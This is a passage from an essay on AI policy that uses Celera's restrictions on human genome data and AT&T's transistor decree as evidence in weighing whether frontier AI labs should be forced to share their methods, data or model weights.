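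Anyone could look at Celera's draft if they agreed not to pass it on or use it commercially. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and any company had to negotiate a licence to sell a product based on the data. Celera stopped sequencing in 2001. Everyone knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said that the drug companies "didn't want to wait for it". Celera was therefore selling them access at most two years early.

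### What was lost while Celera controlled the data

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied what happened to the 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first, about 6 percent of all known human genes. The table compares them with 2,851 other genes that also became available in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Genes Celera sequenced first | Other genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
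| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The table exaggerates the harm, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically promising genes first. Fewer scientists had written about Celera's genes even before anyone sequenced them. Once Williams adjusted for these earlier papers, the gap narrowed from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33. Across several methods and outcomes, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent.

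One of these methods follows the same genes over time. Scientists began publishing more about Celera's genes in the first year the data was public, and continued to do so. Another compares 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with 635 that it released in 2003. Scientists had shown similar interest in both groups beforehand, so the main difference was the extra year of restrictions.

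After 2003, scientists published about as many new papers each year on the genes released that year as on the other group. But through 2008, the genes released in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease. The gap was about what one would expect from losing a year of research.

Companies could have avoided the loss by buying licences, but they usually negotiated only after developing a product. By then Celera could demand a large share of the profit. To ask for a licence, a company also had to describe its idea to Celera, which developed genetic products of its own. Academics did not need a licence for non-commercial work, but one told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

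Some scientists may have worked on other genes instead, in which case the total loss was smaller. And exclusive rights don't always have this effect. Nagler and colleagues cite a later study by Bhaven Sampat and Williams, which found that gene patents did not reduce later research.

### Which of these conditions exist in AI

AT&T shared the transistor while the government was threatening to break it up, and it risked little by sharing because its telephone business was safe. No frontier lab is in quite that position, because the labs compete for customers and no regulator protects their profits. Google comes closest. A federal judge found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and in September 2025 ordered it to share some search data with competitors. But the order covers search rather than how Google trains Gemini, and the data goes to competitors rather than the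 public.

The US government showed its power over AI companies in June 2026, but used it to restrict access to Anthropic's models. The disclosure laws in California and the European Union don't require companies to publish their training methods.

A decree like AT&T's would also do less in AI. Anyone could already read AT&T's patents, so inventors mainly needed permission to use them. AI labs keep their methods as trade secrets, so a regulator would have to make the labs explain them, as Bell did at its 1952 symposium, and could hardly tell whether a lab had left out an important setting. Start-ups would then need chips to use what they had learned, and without chips they might gain as little as AT&T's competitors in telephone equipment did.

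The genome, by contrast, stayed open because public laboratories could do the work themselves. The public draft cost around $300 million, about as much as Celera planned to spend. In AI, public funding is far below private spending. A year of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a computing service that a task force proposed in 2023, would cost about as much as the four largest spenders put into AI every ten hours in 2025.

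The National Science Foundation began a smaller NAIRR pilot in January 2024. It relied partly on donations from some of the companies whose dominance the scheme was meant to offset, including $30 million worth of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft.

Fully open models are the nearest equivalent to the public genome. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases the training data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights. Researchers can search that data for passages that match an Olmo model's answer, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-4. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years, about half from Nvidia, which benefits when more people train models on its chips.

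But Olmo can't end a frontier lab's lead the way the public project ended Celera's. There was only one human genome to sequence, so Celera had little left to sell once the public version was complete. AI labs keep training better models, so a public project that matched one would soon be behind again. Open-weight models do more to limit how long a lead lasts.

Funders could still copy the Bermuda rules by requiring everyone who uses publicly funded computing to quickly release their data, code and results from failed experiments. This would work for academics, who need the computing power, but a frontier lab could avoid the rule by not applying for public computing.

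### The case against forced sharing

A company that expects to lose control of its results has less reason to pay for the research. The U.S. Department of Justice warned in a speech on antitrust remedies that compulsory licensing has "the real potential to harm innovation". Bell Labs grew after 1956, but this is weak evidence against the warning because AT&T's income was protected. The decree also made only existing patents free. From early 1955, AT&T's pending applications became patents more slowly than other companies' did, which suggests that it was delaying them until it could charge royalties.

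Celera better illustrates the risk. It might never have started under the Bermuda rules, and many observers credit it with speeding up the public project. A rough calculation suggests that this benefit could have outweighed the harm from Celera's restrictions, which lasted about one year for 1,047 genes and two years for 635, or 2,317 gene-years. Suppose each gene-year of restriction delayed research by a full year. The race more than made up for this if it brought work on the other 26,200 genes forward by more than about a month on average. The break-even point would be somewhat higher because some of those genes were already public before Celera began, but a few months would probably be enough.

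Williams suggests that a government or another funder could keep the benefit of Celera's entry without the restrictions by paying the company to put its data in the public domain. Buying a frontier lab's newest methods would be extremely expensive, since its lead over competitors depends on them.

Forced sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities. The human genome is of little direct use to someone who wants to do harm, whereas a model that is good at hacking can help criminals as soon as they download it. A 24-hour rule for model weights would leave too little time to test the model or fix the software flaws it could exploit. Even Bell limited its first transistor symposium to people the government trusted.

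A delay would reduce both problems. Inventors made more use of the AT&T patents that Watzinger and colleagues studied once they became free, even though the patents were at least seven years old by then. AI moves faster, so a shorter delay might be enough. For example, the original GPT-4's size and training data are now of little use to competitors. OpenAI might still refuse to publish the training data, because authors and newspapers are suing it for copyright infringement.
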